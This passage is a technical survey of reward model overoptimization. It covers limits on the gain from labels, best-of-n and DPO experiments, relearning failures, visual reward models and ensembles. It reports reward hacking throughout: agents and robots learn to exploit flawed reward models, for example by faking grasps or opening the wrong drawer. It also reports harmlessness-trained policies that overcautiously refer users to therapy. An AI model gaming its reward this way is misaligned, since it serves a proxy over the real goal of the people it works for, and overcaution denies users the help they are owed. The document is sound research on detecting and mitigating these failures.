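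The second step uses only the data. M comparisons include at most 2M different responses. The labels give no information about any other response, so its expected reward is the average. On average, at most 2pM of the compared responses suit the prompt. Even given their exact rewards, a policy could do no better than choose the best one. The best of m draws from a normal distribution exceeds the mean by at most σ√(2 log m) on average. Substituting 2pM for m gives the second limit, except for the added 1, which accounts for the option of choosing an average response.

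Aouad and colleagues show that a policy can come close to this limit. With M comparisons, people can compare every pair among about √(2M) responses, which reveals their full ranking. A policy that picks the highest-ranked suitable response then gains, for large M and K, about σ√(2 · min(K, log(p√(2M)))). This is below the limit by a factor of at most about √2, because log √M is half of log M. The same result holds for large data sets with noisy labels, because each response appears in many comparisons and the noise averages out.

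### How far a policy should move per label

Once K exceeds log(1 + 2pM), further divergence cannot raise the limit on the gain. The table shows this threshold and the corresponding limit for two values of p.

| Comparisons (M) | Threshold, p = 1 | Largest gain, p = 1 | Threshold, p = 0.01 | Largest gain, p = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 600 | 7.1 nats | 3.8σ | 2.6 nats | 2.3σ |
| 6,000 | 9.4 nats | 4.3σ | 4.8 nats | 3.1σ |
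| 60,000 | 11.7 nats | 4.8σ | 7.1 nats | 3.8σ |
| 300,000 | 13.3 nats | 5.2σ | 8.7 nats | 4.2σ |

With ten times as many labels, the policy can usefully diverge about 2.3 nats further from the pretrained model, and with twice as many, about 0.7 nats further. Doubling from 150,000 to 300,000 labels therefore allows no more additional divergence than doubling from 600 to 1,200. With M labels already collected, each additional label allows only about 1/M nats more. In best-of-n sampling, the divergence grows with log n, so the number of samples can usefully grow at most in proportion to the number of labels.

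The theory is less helpful for choosing the initial divergence, because the threshold depends on p, an idealized quantity that Aouad and colleagues do not estimate. p represents how much the suitable responses to different prompts overlap, and so how well labels on one prompt carry over to another. Taken literally, the theory implies that labels are useless for judging a response that nobody compared, even if it closely resembles one that people liked. Real reward models generalize to new responses, so a "response" in the theory is better understood as a group of similar responses.

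The theory also does not explain why the true reward falls after its peak, which happens because trained reward models overrate unfamiliar outputs. In the construction that nearly reaches the limit, the learned reward of each response is its expected true reward, given the labels. A policy optimized against this learned reward may stop improving, but more optimization cannot make it worse on average.

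### Testing the limit with 600 to 300,000 comparisons

Aouad and colleagues tested the dependence on M with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion. They sampled responses to 1,000 prompts, and the gold model labeled 300 pairs for each prompt. The training sets ranged from 600 to 300,000 comparisons. They then applied best-of-n to 128 new prompts, with n up to 8,192, or about 8 nats, and recorded each proxy's highest average gold score at any n.

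For the smallest proxy and noiseless labels, a straight line in √(log M), where M is the number of labels, accounted for 99.2% of the variation in these peak scores. A line in √M accounted for 80.3%, and a line in M for 57.1%. The peak grows much more slowly than √M.

The evidence for the square root of the logarithm is weaker. A line in log M accounted for 99.0% of the variation in the same scores. When the researchers added noise that changed about a third of the labels, log M fit slightly better for the smallest proxy, accounting for 95.4% of the variation against 95.1%. For the two larger proxies with noiseless labels, √(log M) predicted significantly better, but only by a small margin. The two curves are hard to tell apart over this range. If both start and end at the same values, at about 13,000 comparisons the log M curve has completed 50% of its rise and the √(log M) curve 54%.

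In this experiment, data sets with more labels also had more prompts and allowed more training. The smallest covered two prompts and allowed one update of the proxy, while the largest covered 1,000 prompts and allowed 500 updates. Gao and colleagues' result with repeated passes suggests that extra updates alone add little, but the variety of prompts could explain part of the improvement. The good fit from 600 comparisons upward suggests that the threshold Gao and colleagues saw near 2,000 does not apply to every reward model.

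Aouad and colleagues tested best-of-n but did not train a policy. They also tried weighting each of the 8,192 sampled responses in proportion to the exponential of its learned reward, which approximates the exact solution of the KL-penalized objective. The results were similar, but both methods only choose among responses the base policy has already produced. Reinforcement learning can move much further from the base policy, so the rule for how far to move remains untested where overoptimization is likely to be worst.

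### Accuracy as outputs improve

Gold scores show the effect of a reward model's errors, but not how often it picks the wrong output. Bai and colleagues measured this by having people compare outputs for helpfulness. Their final reward model agreed with the human choice on 74% of held-out pairs from the base policy, 70% from the same policy with best-of-n sampling (usually best-of-16), and 67% from a series of policies trained by reinforcement learning.

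Accuracy also fell within their data as they raised the minimum score that both responses in a pair had to exceed. They give three possible reasons: good answers may be harder to tell apart, the data contain few of them, and two high-scoring answers usually have similar scores. Only the lack of data is a problem of coverage. The fall from 74% to 67% therefore doesn't isolate the effect of the shift, especially since this reward model was trained on comparisons from all three sources. A model trained only on the base policy's outputs might have done worse on the third source.

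In another experiment, Bai and colleagues divided their comparisons in half and trained a separate reward model on each half. They optimized a policy against the first model and scored it with both. The scores agreed closely at first, but later the second model gave lower scores than the first. The gap reveals errors in the first model that the policy exploited and the second model did not share. It misses errors that both models made, so it probably understates the problem.

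Crowdworkers also preferred the optimized policies by less than the learned reward predicted. Much of this gap came from a change in prompts. During training, the policy added one response to an existing conversation, but the crowdworkers held whole conversations with the policies. The gap therefore includes more than the errors caused by changes in the policy.

Their harmlessness data had a more obvious gap, containing little about what an excellent answer to a sensitive question looks like, because crowdworkers tried to provoke harmful answers and chose the more harmful of two responses. Policies trained on these data reached the top of the range of harmlessness scores in the comparisons. Many gave the same exaggerated answer to any remotely sensitive question, such as advising any user who expressed displeasure to seek therapy.

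Nearly all the comparisons used to train the reward model came from models with 52 billion parameters, and outputs from much smaller models tended to lie outside this distribution. Policies more than fifty times smaller still improved when trained against the reward model, although their training was less stable.

### Measurements from 2025 and 2026

More recent work also finds that reward models struggle to rank good answers. In *Chasing the Tail*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4.1 write a rubric for each prompt and used GPT-4.1's own preferences as the true reward. The rubrics scored the better response higher in 66.2% of pairs from a base model but in only 40.3% of pairs from a stronger, fully trained model. The researchers counted ties as errors, so the second figure does not mean that the rubrics did worse than guessing, but a tie still gives the policy no reason to prefer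 the better answer.

Zhang and colleagues also explain why accuracy at the top matters so much. In the exact solution of the penalized objective, an output's weight grows exponentially with its learned reward. If the learned rewards are spread evenly from 0 to 1 and β is 0.1, the highest-scoring tenth of the outputs receives 63% of the probability, although the policy has moved only 1.3 nats. The lower half receives less than 1%, so mistakes in ranking those outputs hardly affect the result.

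The analysis assumes that equally good outputs always receive equal scores, which rules out errors like the overrated verse in the earlier example. If such errors can occur, the important outputs are those with the highest learned rewards. Some of these may be mediocre, so a test on excellent answers would miss them.

Zhang and colleagues revised the rubrics by comparing pairs of strong answers from other models. With four pairs per prompt, accuracy on the harder comparisons rose from 40.3% to 49.2%. On medical prompts, the trained policy's win rate against a fixed opponent rose from 21.7% to 31.4%. In longer runs, policies trained on the original rubrics peaked early and then declined rapidly. More thorough revision with varied answers delayed the decline.

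*Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* found a mismatch between test accuracy and usefulness in training, which also shows up when a policy's gold rating declines during training. One judge that reasoned before its verdict agreed with the gold model on 83% of test pairs, compared with 60% for the same model before it was trained as a judge. The policy trained against the more accurate judge reached a gold rating of 803 but had fallen to 501 by step 460, when a policy trained against the less accurate judge was at 542. The test pairs were stories written by people, while during policy training the judges compared stories written by the policy. The gold model had also learned from human-written stories, so its own ratings may have become less reliable as the policy changed.

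Overall accuracy also gives every mistake equal weight, though some mistakes harm training more than others. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) finds that measures that account for an error's harm better predict which reward model will train the better policy. These measures were less predictive when computed on prompts that differed from the training prompts.

A reward model can stay reliable during optimization. In *Calibrated Decision Rewards*, Agnihotri and Kapoor (2026) trained a small language model on mathematics problems, using as the reward a judge's estimate of the probability that an answer was correct. They compared these estimates with the answer key for the 25,600 answers the policy wrote during 100 training steps. The average gap between predicted probability and accuracy was about 7 percentage points, half that of a judge built on the same language model but not specially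 trained. The gap between reward and accuracy stayed stable. The policy's score on a standard test rose from 72.2% to 76.8%, almost exactly what training on the answer key achieved.

The judge did worse in a separate run on problems that the base policy mostly failed. On average, it gave answers a 28% chance of being correct, but only 17% were. Harder prompts probably explain much of this gap, since the researchers had set the judge's probabilities using a broader range of problems. The main result is encouraging, but it comes from a company testing its own judge in a short run, on a subject where answers are clearly right or wrong.

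A rise in true reward can also hide a growing fault. In the robot experiments of *CriticHack* (2026), policies trained against a visual reward model succeeded more often as training continued, but one kind of failure also became more common, which a plot of overall success would not have shown. The researchers measured both rates from the simulator's state, independently of the reward model.

### Overoptimization without a separate reward model

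Some methods train the policy directly on comparisons. The best known, direct preference optimization (DPO), inverts the exact solution of the penalized objective. It treats β · log(π(y|x) / π₀(y|x)) as the learned reward of a response and adjusts the policy until these rewards fit people's choices. Because no separate model scores new outputs, the policy seems to have nothing to exploit.

Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, nevertheless found similar curves for DPO and two related methods. They trained models of 1 to 6.9 billion parameters to summarize Reddit posts, and used GPT-4 to compare the results with summaries written by people. As they allowed more divergence, the win rate rose and then fell. When the limits on divergence were loose, the win rate often peaked a quarter of the way through the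 first pass over the data. Gao and colleagues' formula for reinforcement learning fit the win rates well, but a quadratic in d fit about equally well. The largest model showed little or no decline under one of the three methods, identity preference optimization (IPO).

Rafailov and colleagues trace the problem to comparisons that more than one policy can fit equally well. Suppose there are three possible responses, A, B and C, and the data contain one vote for A over B and one for B over A. A policy that gives A and B half the time each fits these votes as well as possible, but so does a policy that almost always gives C, which nobody has judged, as long as it is equally likely to give A or B.

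## What happens when a new agent is trained from scratch on a finished reward model

A reward model that worked for training one agent can fail when a new agent is trained on it from scratch. Christiano and colleagues trained simulated robots to progress from random movements to backflips, using reward models that learned from comparisons collected throughout training. When other researchers froze reward models built this way and trained new agents on them, some of the new agents did far worse than the original ones.

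### The retraining test

The test has four steps:

1. Train a reward model and an agent together, collecting comparisons on the agent's behavior as it improves.
2. Freeze the reward model.
3. Train a new agent, starting from random parameters, on the frozen reward model.
4. Compare the true reward that the two agents earn.

Scoring the new agent requires a known true reward, so researchers run the test in games and simulators. In *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*, McKinney, Krueger and colleagues (2023) call it a relearning failure when the new agent earns a low true reward even though the first agent did well.

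Such a failure does no harm if the developers only want the first agent, since they can keep its policy and discard the reward model. But Leike and colleagues list reuse among the advantages of reward modeling. Because the reward model describes what to achieve and the policy how to achieve it, developers should be able to plug a more capable agent into the same setup later. McKinney and colleagues argue that a method whose rewards cannot train a new agent has at most learned a policy, with the reward model as a training aid.

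A new agent may behave in ways the first one never did, so the test can also reveal errors that held-out comparisons miss, like the overrated verse in the earlier example.

### Why the first agent can do well anyway

While people keep labeling an agent's latest behavior, the reward model only needs to be right about what that agent is doing at the time. Suppose a simulated robot is learning to run, and the reward model overrates sliding on its back. If the robot starts to slide, people see clips of it and vote against them, and the next version of the reward model scores sliding lower. If the robot never tries sliding, nobody labels it, and the error stays in the finished reward model. A new agent starting from different random parameters may discover sliding early on, when nobody is labeling clips anymore to correct the score.

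The first agent also trains on a series of reward models, each fitted to the comparisons available at that stage. By the time the finished model exists, the agent already runs well, and the reward only has to keep it running well. A new agent trained on the finished model needs useful guidance from its first random movements onward, and the model may provide little if most of the comparisons show good running.

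A new agent trained on a finished reward model can fail for two different reasons. The reward model may score bad behavior too highly, so the agent learns it, or its scores may be too flat or too noisy for an untrained agent to improve.

### Three of nine Atari games

Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018), in *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, ran the test on nine games. Their first agents began by imitating human demonstrations, then trained on a reward model that kept learning from new comparisons between two clips of about 1.7 seconds each, 6,800 comparisons in all. In most experiments, a program chose between the clips based on the true game score. The researchers blacked out the score on the screen so that the reward model could not rely on it.

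They then took the reward model from the most successful run in each game, froze it and trained a new agent on it from scratch. This agent had a fully trained reward model from the start, but it did not do significantly better in any game than the agents that had trained alongside the reward model. It did much worse in Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye. The training curves for these three games, one run each, show the learned reward rising steeply while the game score collapses.

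These agents found behavior that the reward model scored highly but that did not earn a high score in the game. Ibarz and colleagues had picked these three games because they are hard to explore, but poor exploration alone would not explain this result, since an agent that merely failed to find anything useful would also have had a low learned reward.

The researchers had earlier compared learned reward with game score, but only on the play of agents that had developed together with their reward models. This comparison gave little warning of the problems that appeared when a new agent was trained from scratch. When a program supplied the labels, learned reward and score matched reasonably well in most games. In Montezuma's Revenge, they matched for the reward model trained on the program's labels but not for the one trained on human labels.

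Persistent exploitation appeared only with frozen reward models. When labeling continued, the game score sometimes dropped while the learned reward rose, but only temporarily. The paper covers the experiment in half a page and does not examine why training failed in three games but not in the other six.

### More training for the first agent, worse results for the next

McKinney and colleagues looked for conditions that make relearning failures more or less severe. Their main experiment used HalfCheetah, a simulated robot that earns true reward for moving forward quickly, minus a penalty for large actions. A program compared 2,000 pairs of movement segments, each 50 steps long, over 50 rounds of labeling. It sampled its answers from the Bradley-Terry probabilities, so it sometimes chose the worse segment, as people do.

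The researchers varied how long the first agent trained between rounds, from 20,000 to 160,000 steps (1 million to 8 million in total), while keeping the number of comparisons the same. For each setting, they ran reward learning ten times and trained five new agents on each frozen reward model, for a total of 50 new agents. The new agents used the same learning algorithm as the first.

With more training, the first agents earned more true reward, but the new agents earned less. Most earlier research had judged settings by the first agent's performance. A developer who did the same here would have chosen the longest training, which produced the reward models that were worst for training new agents.

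To find out why, McKinney and colleagues examined the comparisons from example runs. In a run with 8 million steps, most segments had a high true reward. In a run with 1 million steps, the segments covered the range from poor to good movement much more evenly. An agent that trains for 160,000 steps between rounds can become competent after only a few rounds, so people, or the program standing in for them, see few examples of partly learned movement.

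The researchers suspect that the reward model then overfits to good running and gives a random agent poor guidance. A model trained mostly on comparisons between fast and slightly faster running may not reliably rank two clumsy first attempts.

This explanation fits the data, but the experiment does not prove it. A direct test would add segments of poor movement to the comparisons from the 8-million-step runs and check whether the new agents improve. HalfCheetah's true reward is also very simple, nearly linear in the robot's observations and actions. McKinney and colleagues warn that the failures in Atari may have a different cause, and that fixes that work at this scale may not work at a larger one.

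The effect did not appear in every environment the researchers tried. In a 10-by-10 grid with a single rewarding corner, training the first agent for longer did not noticeably hurt the performance of the new agents, which did slightly better than the first ones. The learned reward still moved further from the true reward after about 400,000 steps, as measured by EPIC, which ignores rescaling and certain other changes that leave the best policy the same. They suggest that an agent in such a small grid either finds the best policy or explores so little that reward learning fails completely, which leaves little room for a gradual decline.

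### Spurious rewards in rooms nobody visited

A second grid made the errors themselves visible. A wall with a narrow gap divided its 20 by 20 cells into an "inside" and an "outside" room. True rewards ranged from −1 to 10, and the agent earned them by staying inside. The first agents mostly stayed there, so the 2,500 comparisons contained little evidence about the outside room.

The reward model received the agent's location as a list with one entry per cell, all zeros except at the agent's cell. This format doesn't encode which cells are adjacent. If a cell never appears in the comparisons, the weights attached to its entry keep their random starting values, so its score is largely due to chance. Some of these scores were higher than the learned reward of any cell the first agent had visited.

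One such cell can be enough to make a new agent fail. The agents in this experiment discounted future rewards by 1% per step, so a cell that gives a reward of 10 at every step has a total value of 1,000 to an agent that stays there forever. Suppose a cell in the outside room has a learned reward of 12, for a total value of 1,200. An agent would gain by leaving the first cell for this one even if the move took 18 unrewarded steps, which is enough to cross most of the grid.

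In 20 runs with single reward models, some new policies earned much more true reward than the first agents, but almost as many earned much less, in some cases close to zero. McKinney and colleagues then used the average score of five reward models, each trained on a different resampling of the comparisons, and every new policy did at least as well as the corresponding first agent. Averaging makes extreme scores rarer because random errors in unvisited cells partly cancel. If the five errors are independent and equally large, averaging cuts their typical size by more than half. The first agents did about equally well with one reward model or five, so their results alone would not have shown the benefit.

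The test in this grid was harsher than those in HalfCheetah and Atari because the researchers calculated a nearly optimal policy for the learned reward directly, instead of training new agents by trial and error. This calculation takes every cell's score into account, including cells that an exploring agent might never reach, so it shows what a very thorough optimizer would do. The HalfCheetah reward models were single networks, so it is unknown whether averaging several would have helped there.

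Not all learned rewards fail when researchers train a new agent on them. Rewards produced by preference-based reward repair, which uses comparisons to correct an existing reward function, mostly still worked.

### Finding an accidental cue by inspection

A reward model can also use the wrong rule and still correctly score every situation of the kind it was trained on. Michaud, Gleave and Russell found an example in *Understanding Learned Reward Functions* (2020) by examining which parts of an image affected the score.

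The agent moved around a small grid toward a goal block, which appeared in either the top left or the bottom right corner. It earned a reward of 1 when it covered the block and 0 otherwise. The researchers trained a neural network to predict the true reward from images taken before and after each move by an expert agent. This should be easier than learning from comparisons, because the network sees the correct reward every time.

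They then calculated how much slightly lightening or darkening each pixel would change the score. The score depended almost entirely on the second image. That was odd, because an agent standing on the goal hides it, so only the first image shows where the goal was. The researchers guessed that the network was using a shortcut, giving 1 if no goal block was visible and 0 if one was. In the expert's data, the block disappears only when the agent covers it, so the shortcut always gives the same score as the true rule.

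Michaud and colleagues confirmed the guess with images that could not occur in the original game. When they erased the goal block, the score rose to about 1, although the agent had reached nothing. When they added a second block, the score was close to 0 even as the agent reached one of the two. With many blocks, the score became strongly negative.

New policies trained on this reward model in a grid with two goals did surprisingly well, almost matching those trained on the true reward. Reaching a goal now scored about 0, but every other move scored slightly below 0, so reaching a goal was still the best option. The learned reward would have failed badly if the grid had contained an object that removed all the goal blocks, because an agent could then have earned the reward by destroying its goals.

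In the Atari game Seaquest, the reward model relied mainly on another accidental cue, the score display. Removing the display made the model's output much noisier. A policy trained on this noisy reward still earned 540 points, compared with 712 for a policy trained with the display present. Part of the drop may not be due to the reward model, since removing the display also lowered the score of a policy trained on the true reward, from 1,746 points to 934.

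Developers can inspect a reward model to see what it responds to before anyone trains an agent on it, but they can't learn from inspection whether a flaw will matter. That depends on whether a new agent can find a situation where the cue the model responds to no longer coincides with the intended goal, and whether the model gives more reward for following the cue than for pursuing the goal.

### Visual reward models in exploration games

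Many researchers now skip the first agent and use a vision-language model, a network trained on images together with text, to judge whether an agent's behavior matches a written instruction. This reward model was not trained on behavior from the new agent or from any earlier agent learning the same task.

In *The Dark Side of Rich Rewards*, Huang, Liu and colleagues (2024) tested two reward models of this kind in three environments where the game itself rarely gives a reward. They first fine-tuned the vision-language models on expert play. Pixl2R scored only the current frame, while ELLM− scored changes over time. The agents received these visual rewards in addition to the game's own. For comparison, the researchers trained some agents on the game's reward alone and others on the game's reward plus a bonus for finding something new.

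| Added reward | Montezuma's Revenge | Minigrid | Crafter |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.151 | 24.9 | 16.8 |
| Bonus for novelty | 0.174 | 55.5 | 19.7 |
| Pixl2R | 0.142 | 12.4 | 9.4 |
| ELLM− | 0.150 | 19.4 | 10.8 |

Agents trained with the visual rewards did worse than agents given no added reward, although the difference in Montezuma's Revenge was small. A map of that game showed that the reward model gave agents rewards across large areas. The task was to take a key and leave the room, but agents also received rewards for falling off cliffs.

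Part of the cause is that these models convert the behavior and the instruction into lists of numbers and compare the two, so an incomplete attempt can still score as similar to the instruction. The models gave high scores to reversed actions, negated instructions and tasks done in the wrong order. In tasks with several steps, agents tended to repeat the easiest rewarded action instead of finishing.

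Huang, Liu and colleagues also tested whether false rewards do more damage than missed ones, using reward models with known faults. One model rewarded every subgoal correctly but also gave a small, one-time reward at some other locations. Another omitted some of the correct rewards. The false rewards did more damage because they draw the agent to places it will have to leave again, while a missed reward only leaves it without a hint.

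The researchers acknowledge that very sparse rewards and long tasks may exaggerate the harm from false rewards. The games also look different from the photographs and videos that vision-language models are mostly trained on. The researchers attribute the many correct actions that the reward models missed in Minigrid to its abstract shapes.

### Robots that start with random actions

The closest recent test of from-scratch learning is *SOLE-R1* (Schroeder, Weng and colleagues, 2026), which trained robots that began with random actions and had no demonstrations, true reward or success labels. Their only reward was a vision-language model's running estimate of progress toward a written goal, such as "Open the drawer". The 40 tasks covered four sets of simulated environments and one real robot.

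The researchers compared their own reward model, SOLE-R1, with others, including the 2025 general-purpose models GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro. Robots trained with SOLE-R1 reached at least 50% success on 24 tasks, compared with 7 for GPT-5 and 5 for Gemini. With most reward models that estimated progress without first reasoning in text, robots almost never succeeded, except on a few tasks in one of the simulators.

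For each task, Schroeder and colleagues plotted the reward model's estimate of progress against the true success of the final policy. With GPT-5 and the Gemini models, most failures combined high estimated progress with low true success, as in the three failed Atari games. With SOLE-R1, both were usually low when a task failed. SOLE-R1 correctly gave the robot's failed attempts low scores, but the scores were too flat or too noisy for the robot to improve.

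A manual review covered 100 attempts, divided among the reward models. The main error was rewarding success that hadn't happened in 42% of the failures with GPT-5, 38% with Gemini 3 Pro, 35% with Gemini Robotics-ER (a version for robots) and 9% with SOLE-R1. These are shares of failures, so they don't show how often each model approves a failed attempt, and each is based on few cases. The GPT-5 and Gemini models scored a blocked view as a lifted object, or a gripper near an object as a grasp, and the robots learned to create such scenes. SOLE-R1 more often missed brief events, such as the moment a gripper touches a handle.

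An experiment with SOLE-R1 bears directly on McKinney and colleagues' explanation. The reward model's training data included failed attempts, which the researchers created by inserting random actions into expert demonstrations in a simulator. When they removed these attempts and trained only on near-expert behavior, robots exploited the reward model much more. The robots hovered near objects or lined up with them, and the reward model scored this as progress. The reduced data still included expert videos with sections played backward, so artificial examples of lost progress were not enough to prevent the problem. This is stronger evidence than McKinney and colleagues' comparison, because the researchers deliberately changed the data to test whether a reward model needs examples of bad behavior. However, the reward model in this experiment gave inflated scores, while the earlier problem was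 only poor guidance.

In *Robometer*, Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026) include failures in their training data for the same reason. They point out that a robot exploring by reinforcement learning produces failures that differ substantially from a reward model's training data. Their model, also called Robometer, learned from over a million recordings, including many failed attempts. Yet it was among the models that had little success in Schroeder and colleagues' from-scratch tests, so including failures in the training data does not guarantee a usable reward.

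Nearly all of these results come from simulation, where the researchers ran each experiment with three random seeds. They ran each real-robot experiment only once.

### Visual reward models with a trained starting policy

The same kind of reward model can work much better when the robot already has some skill. In *RoboReward*, Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues (2026) started with a policy trained on human demonstrations and improved it on a real robot. Their reward model, also called RoboReward, scored video of each attempt from 1 to 5. The policy's success rate rose from 5% to 50% at moving a toy monkey onto a towel, and from 10% to 80% at opening a drawer. On the same tasks, it reached 75% and 90% when a person judged every attempt, but only 10% and 45% when Gemini Robotics-ER did. Each figure comes from 20 trials.

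In Schroeder and colleagues' experiments, by contrast, robots that started with random actions and trained on RoboReward's scores achieved almost nothing on most tasks. The starting policy was different, but so were the tasks and robots. RoboReward also scores only complete attempts, so an untrained robot may get the same lowest score every time and learn nothing from it.

Lee and colleagues also found that a reward model's accuracy on held-out attempts predicted how well policies trained on it would perform, with a correlation of 0.83 across three simulated tasks. This suggests that developers could use held-out accuracy to test a reward model before training on it. But these policies, too, had learned from demonstrations first, so the finding may not carry over to agents that start with random actions.

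Even with a trained starting policy, good average accuracy can hide a serious error. In the *CriticHack* experiments, the agent was supposed to open the middle drawer of a cabinet. As successes became more common, so did attempts that opened the upper drawer instead. On the initial policy's attempts, Robometer ranked a random success above a random failure 85% of the time, but only 54% of the time, close to chance, when the failure was opening the wrong drawer. In a related set of attempts, its success test passed 89% of the wrong-drawer failures but only 73% of the real successes.

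Training against Robometer raised success by 10.2 percentage points and wrong-drawer failures by 10.9. Training on the simulator's true measure of completion raised success by 13.9 points and left wrong-drawer failures almost unchanged. On a real robot, wrong-drawer failures rose from 8.3% to 24.2% of attempts after training against Robometer.

*CriticHack* explains this with the exact solution of the KL-penalized objective. When optimization is weak, a kind of behavior becomes more common if its average learned reward is higher than that of the behavior it can replace. Wrong-drawer failures averaged 0.61, slightly below the 0.64 for successes but far above the 0.32 for all attempts. Both could therefore grow at the expense of attempts that achieved little. The researchers turned this rule into a check that developers can run before training by scoring several hundred of the initial policy's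 attempts and looking for failures with above-average scores. The check's predictions held in all nine main studies, and seven of those predictions were made in advance.

This check would give less protection to an agent that starts from scratch, because it can only flag failures that the initial policy already produces. A robot making random movements may never open a drawer at all. If it later learns to open the wrong drawer, its first attempts would have included no example of that mistake to score.

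## Ensembles of reward models

An ensemble combines the scores of several reward models trained for the same task, so that a mistake by one does less damage. Christiano and colleagues averaged several reward models in 2017. In McKinney and colleagues' divided grid, averaging five models made extreme scores rarer in unvisited cells. How much an ensemble helps depends on whether its members make different mistakes.

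### Why reward models disagree about unfamiliar outputs

Training pushes every model in the ensemble toward the same choices on the labeled pairs. The scores the models give other outputs also depend on chance details of each training run, such as the random starting weights and the order of the comparisons. If five models predict people's choices equally well but their scores for an unusual answer range from 0 to 6, the labels did not determine that answer's score. Disagreement is therefore a sign of epistemic uncertainty, the kind that more labels would reduce.

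With enough data, the models can agree even when the labels are noisy. If people split evenly between two answers, for example, all five models should score the two about equally. With limited data, noise can also make the models disagree, because each one fits the mistaken labels a little differently.

In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) measured how much similarly trained reward models differ. They pretrained Google's T5 language model five times at each of three sizes, from 220 million to 3 billion parameters. Runs of the same size differed only in the random seed, which sets the starting weights and the sample of training text. They then fine-tuned each copy five times, giving 25 reward models per task and size. On held-out comparisons of Reddit summaries, the largest models averaged 71.4% accuracy, with a standard deviation of only 0.8 percentage points.

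The same models differed much more when used to select outputs. When one model picked the best of 64 summaries, it scored its choice an average of 2.21 points higher than a random summary. The gain was 1.96 points when scored by models fine-tuned from the same pretrained copy, and 1.68 points, about a quarter less than the original 2.21, when scored by models with different pretraining. Two models chose the same summary out of 64 in 43% of cases if they shared their pretraining and in 26% if they did not. Reinforcement learning also reduced agreement between models, especially when the KL penalty was weak.

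### Three ways to combine the scores

Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, tested three rules for turning the scores r₁, …, rₖ of k models into a single reward:

- mean: (r₁ + … + rₖ) / k
- minimum: the lowest of r₁, …, rₖ
- variance rule: mean − λ · variance

The variance is the average squared distance of the scores from their mean, and λ sets how much disagreement lowers the reward. The table applies the rules to three answers to the same prompt, with λ = 0.5.

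| Answer | Five scores | Mean | Minimum | Variance rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar | 2.1, 1.9, 2.0, 2.2, 1.8 | 2.0 | 1.8 | 1.99 |
| Odd | 6, 1, 4, 0, 3 | 2.8 | 0 | 0.52 |
| Bad, but overrated by all | 4, 4, 4, 4, 4 | 4.0 | 4.0 | 4.0 |

The odd answer has a higher mean score than the familiar one, largely because one model gave it a 6, so ranking by the mean selects it. Ranking by the minimum rejects it because another model gave it a 0. The variance of its scores is 4.56, so the variance rule subtracts 2.28 points and rejects it too. Both rejections could be mistakes, since the odd answer might be better than the familiar one.

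All five models overrate the third answer by the same amount, so their scores have zero variance, the minimum equals the mean, and every rule picks this bad answer over the other two.

The minimum and the variance rule also require the models' scores to share a zero point, which training on comparisons alone does not set. Adding a different constant to each model's scores for a prompt does not change which answer has the highest mean. But a model that scored every answer 10 points too high would almost never give the lowest score, so it would have almost no effect on the minimum. Eisenstein and colleagues prevent this by adding a term to the training loss that pulls the sum of the two scores in each comparison toward zero.

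The three rules are closely related. Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, derive them from one formula:

combined reward = −c · log( average of exp(−rᵢ / c) ).

This formula gives the lowest value that a reweighted average of the scores can take if each nat of KL divergence from equal weights adds c points. When c is very large, the weights stay equal and the result is the mean. As c approaches zero, all the weight can go to the lowest score and the result is the minimum. If the scores follow a normal distribution, the formula becomes the variance rule with λ = 1/(2c).

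If real scores are not normally distributed, the variance rule can be too cautious. For the odd answer, the variance rule with λ = 0.5 gives 0.52, while the exact formula with the corresponding c = 1 gives 1.25. With λ = 1, the variance rule gives −1.76, which is lower than any of the five scores. Hahami and colleagues also point out that a variance estimated from five models has a typical error of about 71%. They suggest setting c equal to the strength of the KL penalty, which would leave no extra number to tune, but they did not test this in training.

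### Ensembles against a gold reward model

Coste and colleagues repeated Gao and colleagues' gold-model experiment with openly available models. A 7-billion-parameter gold model labeled pairs of answers to 46,000 prompts. The researchers trained five proxy reward models on the same labels, changing only the random seed, and optimized a 1.4-billion-parameter policy. Most of the proxies had 44 million parameters. In half of the comparison, they also reversed 25% of the labels, because human annotators disagree at about that rate.

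In best-of-n sampling with up to 12,500 samples (a KL divergence of 8.4 nats), all three rules reached a higher final gold score than the average single proxy, by about 30% with clean labels and about 75% with noisy ones. The gold score never declined with the minimum or the variance rule, but it did with the mean when the labels were noisy.

The percentages depend on the gold model's zero point, so win rates are easier to interpret. With noisy labels, the gold model scored the ensemble's choice higher than a single proxy's choice on about 58% of prompts, whichever rule the ensemble used. With 1.3-billion-parameter proxies, the figure rose to 72% for the mean and 74% for the variance rule.

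In reinforcement learning without a KL penalty, the minimum and the variance rule reduced overoptimization but did not eliminate it. Adding a small penalty of 0.01 prevented it with no notable loss of gold score. A single proxy needed a penalty of 0.2 to prevent overoptimization, and the policy then improved much less. The ensemble runs with the small penalty also remained stable when training lasted 10,000 steps instead of 3,000.

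The cautious rules had a larger advantage here than in best-of-n. With the 1.3-billion-parameter proxies and noisy labels, policies trained on the variance rule beat those trained on single proxies 63% of the time, compared with 56% for policies trained on the mean. This may be because training on the mean leads to answers on which the ensemble's members disagree. With noisy labels, it raised the variance of the members' scores about 2.5 times, while training on the variance rule raised it by only about 20%. *Pessimism's Paradox* (2026) describes the same mechanism, in which a policy trained on the mean quickly finds answers that some members, but not all, score too highly.

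Four or five members were enough. Ensembles of three did noticeably worse than ensembles of four, but a fifth member added little. Ensembling also added to the gains from larger proxies and more labels.

Accuracy on held-out data did not show which individual proxy reward models were safe to optimize. In one set of five, optimizing the proxy with the highest validation loss did not lead to overoptimization, while optimizing others with lower losses did. A developer who trained several reward models and kept the one with the best test result could have picked one that was less safe to optimize. Combining the models avoids this risk.

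The label noise in this experiment favored ensembles because randomly reversed labels do not push every member toward the same wrong rule. People's mistakes are often systematic, such as a preference for longer answers.

### Different pretraining or only different fine-tuning

Eisenstein and colleagues trained their reward models on human comparisons and reached a less hopeful conclusion. They compared two kinds of five-member ensemble. In one, all the members came from the same pretrained model and differed only in the random seed for fine-tuning. In the other, each member was pretrained separately.

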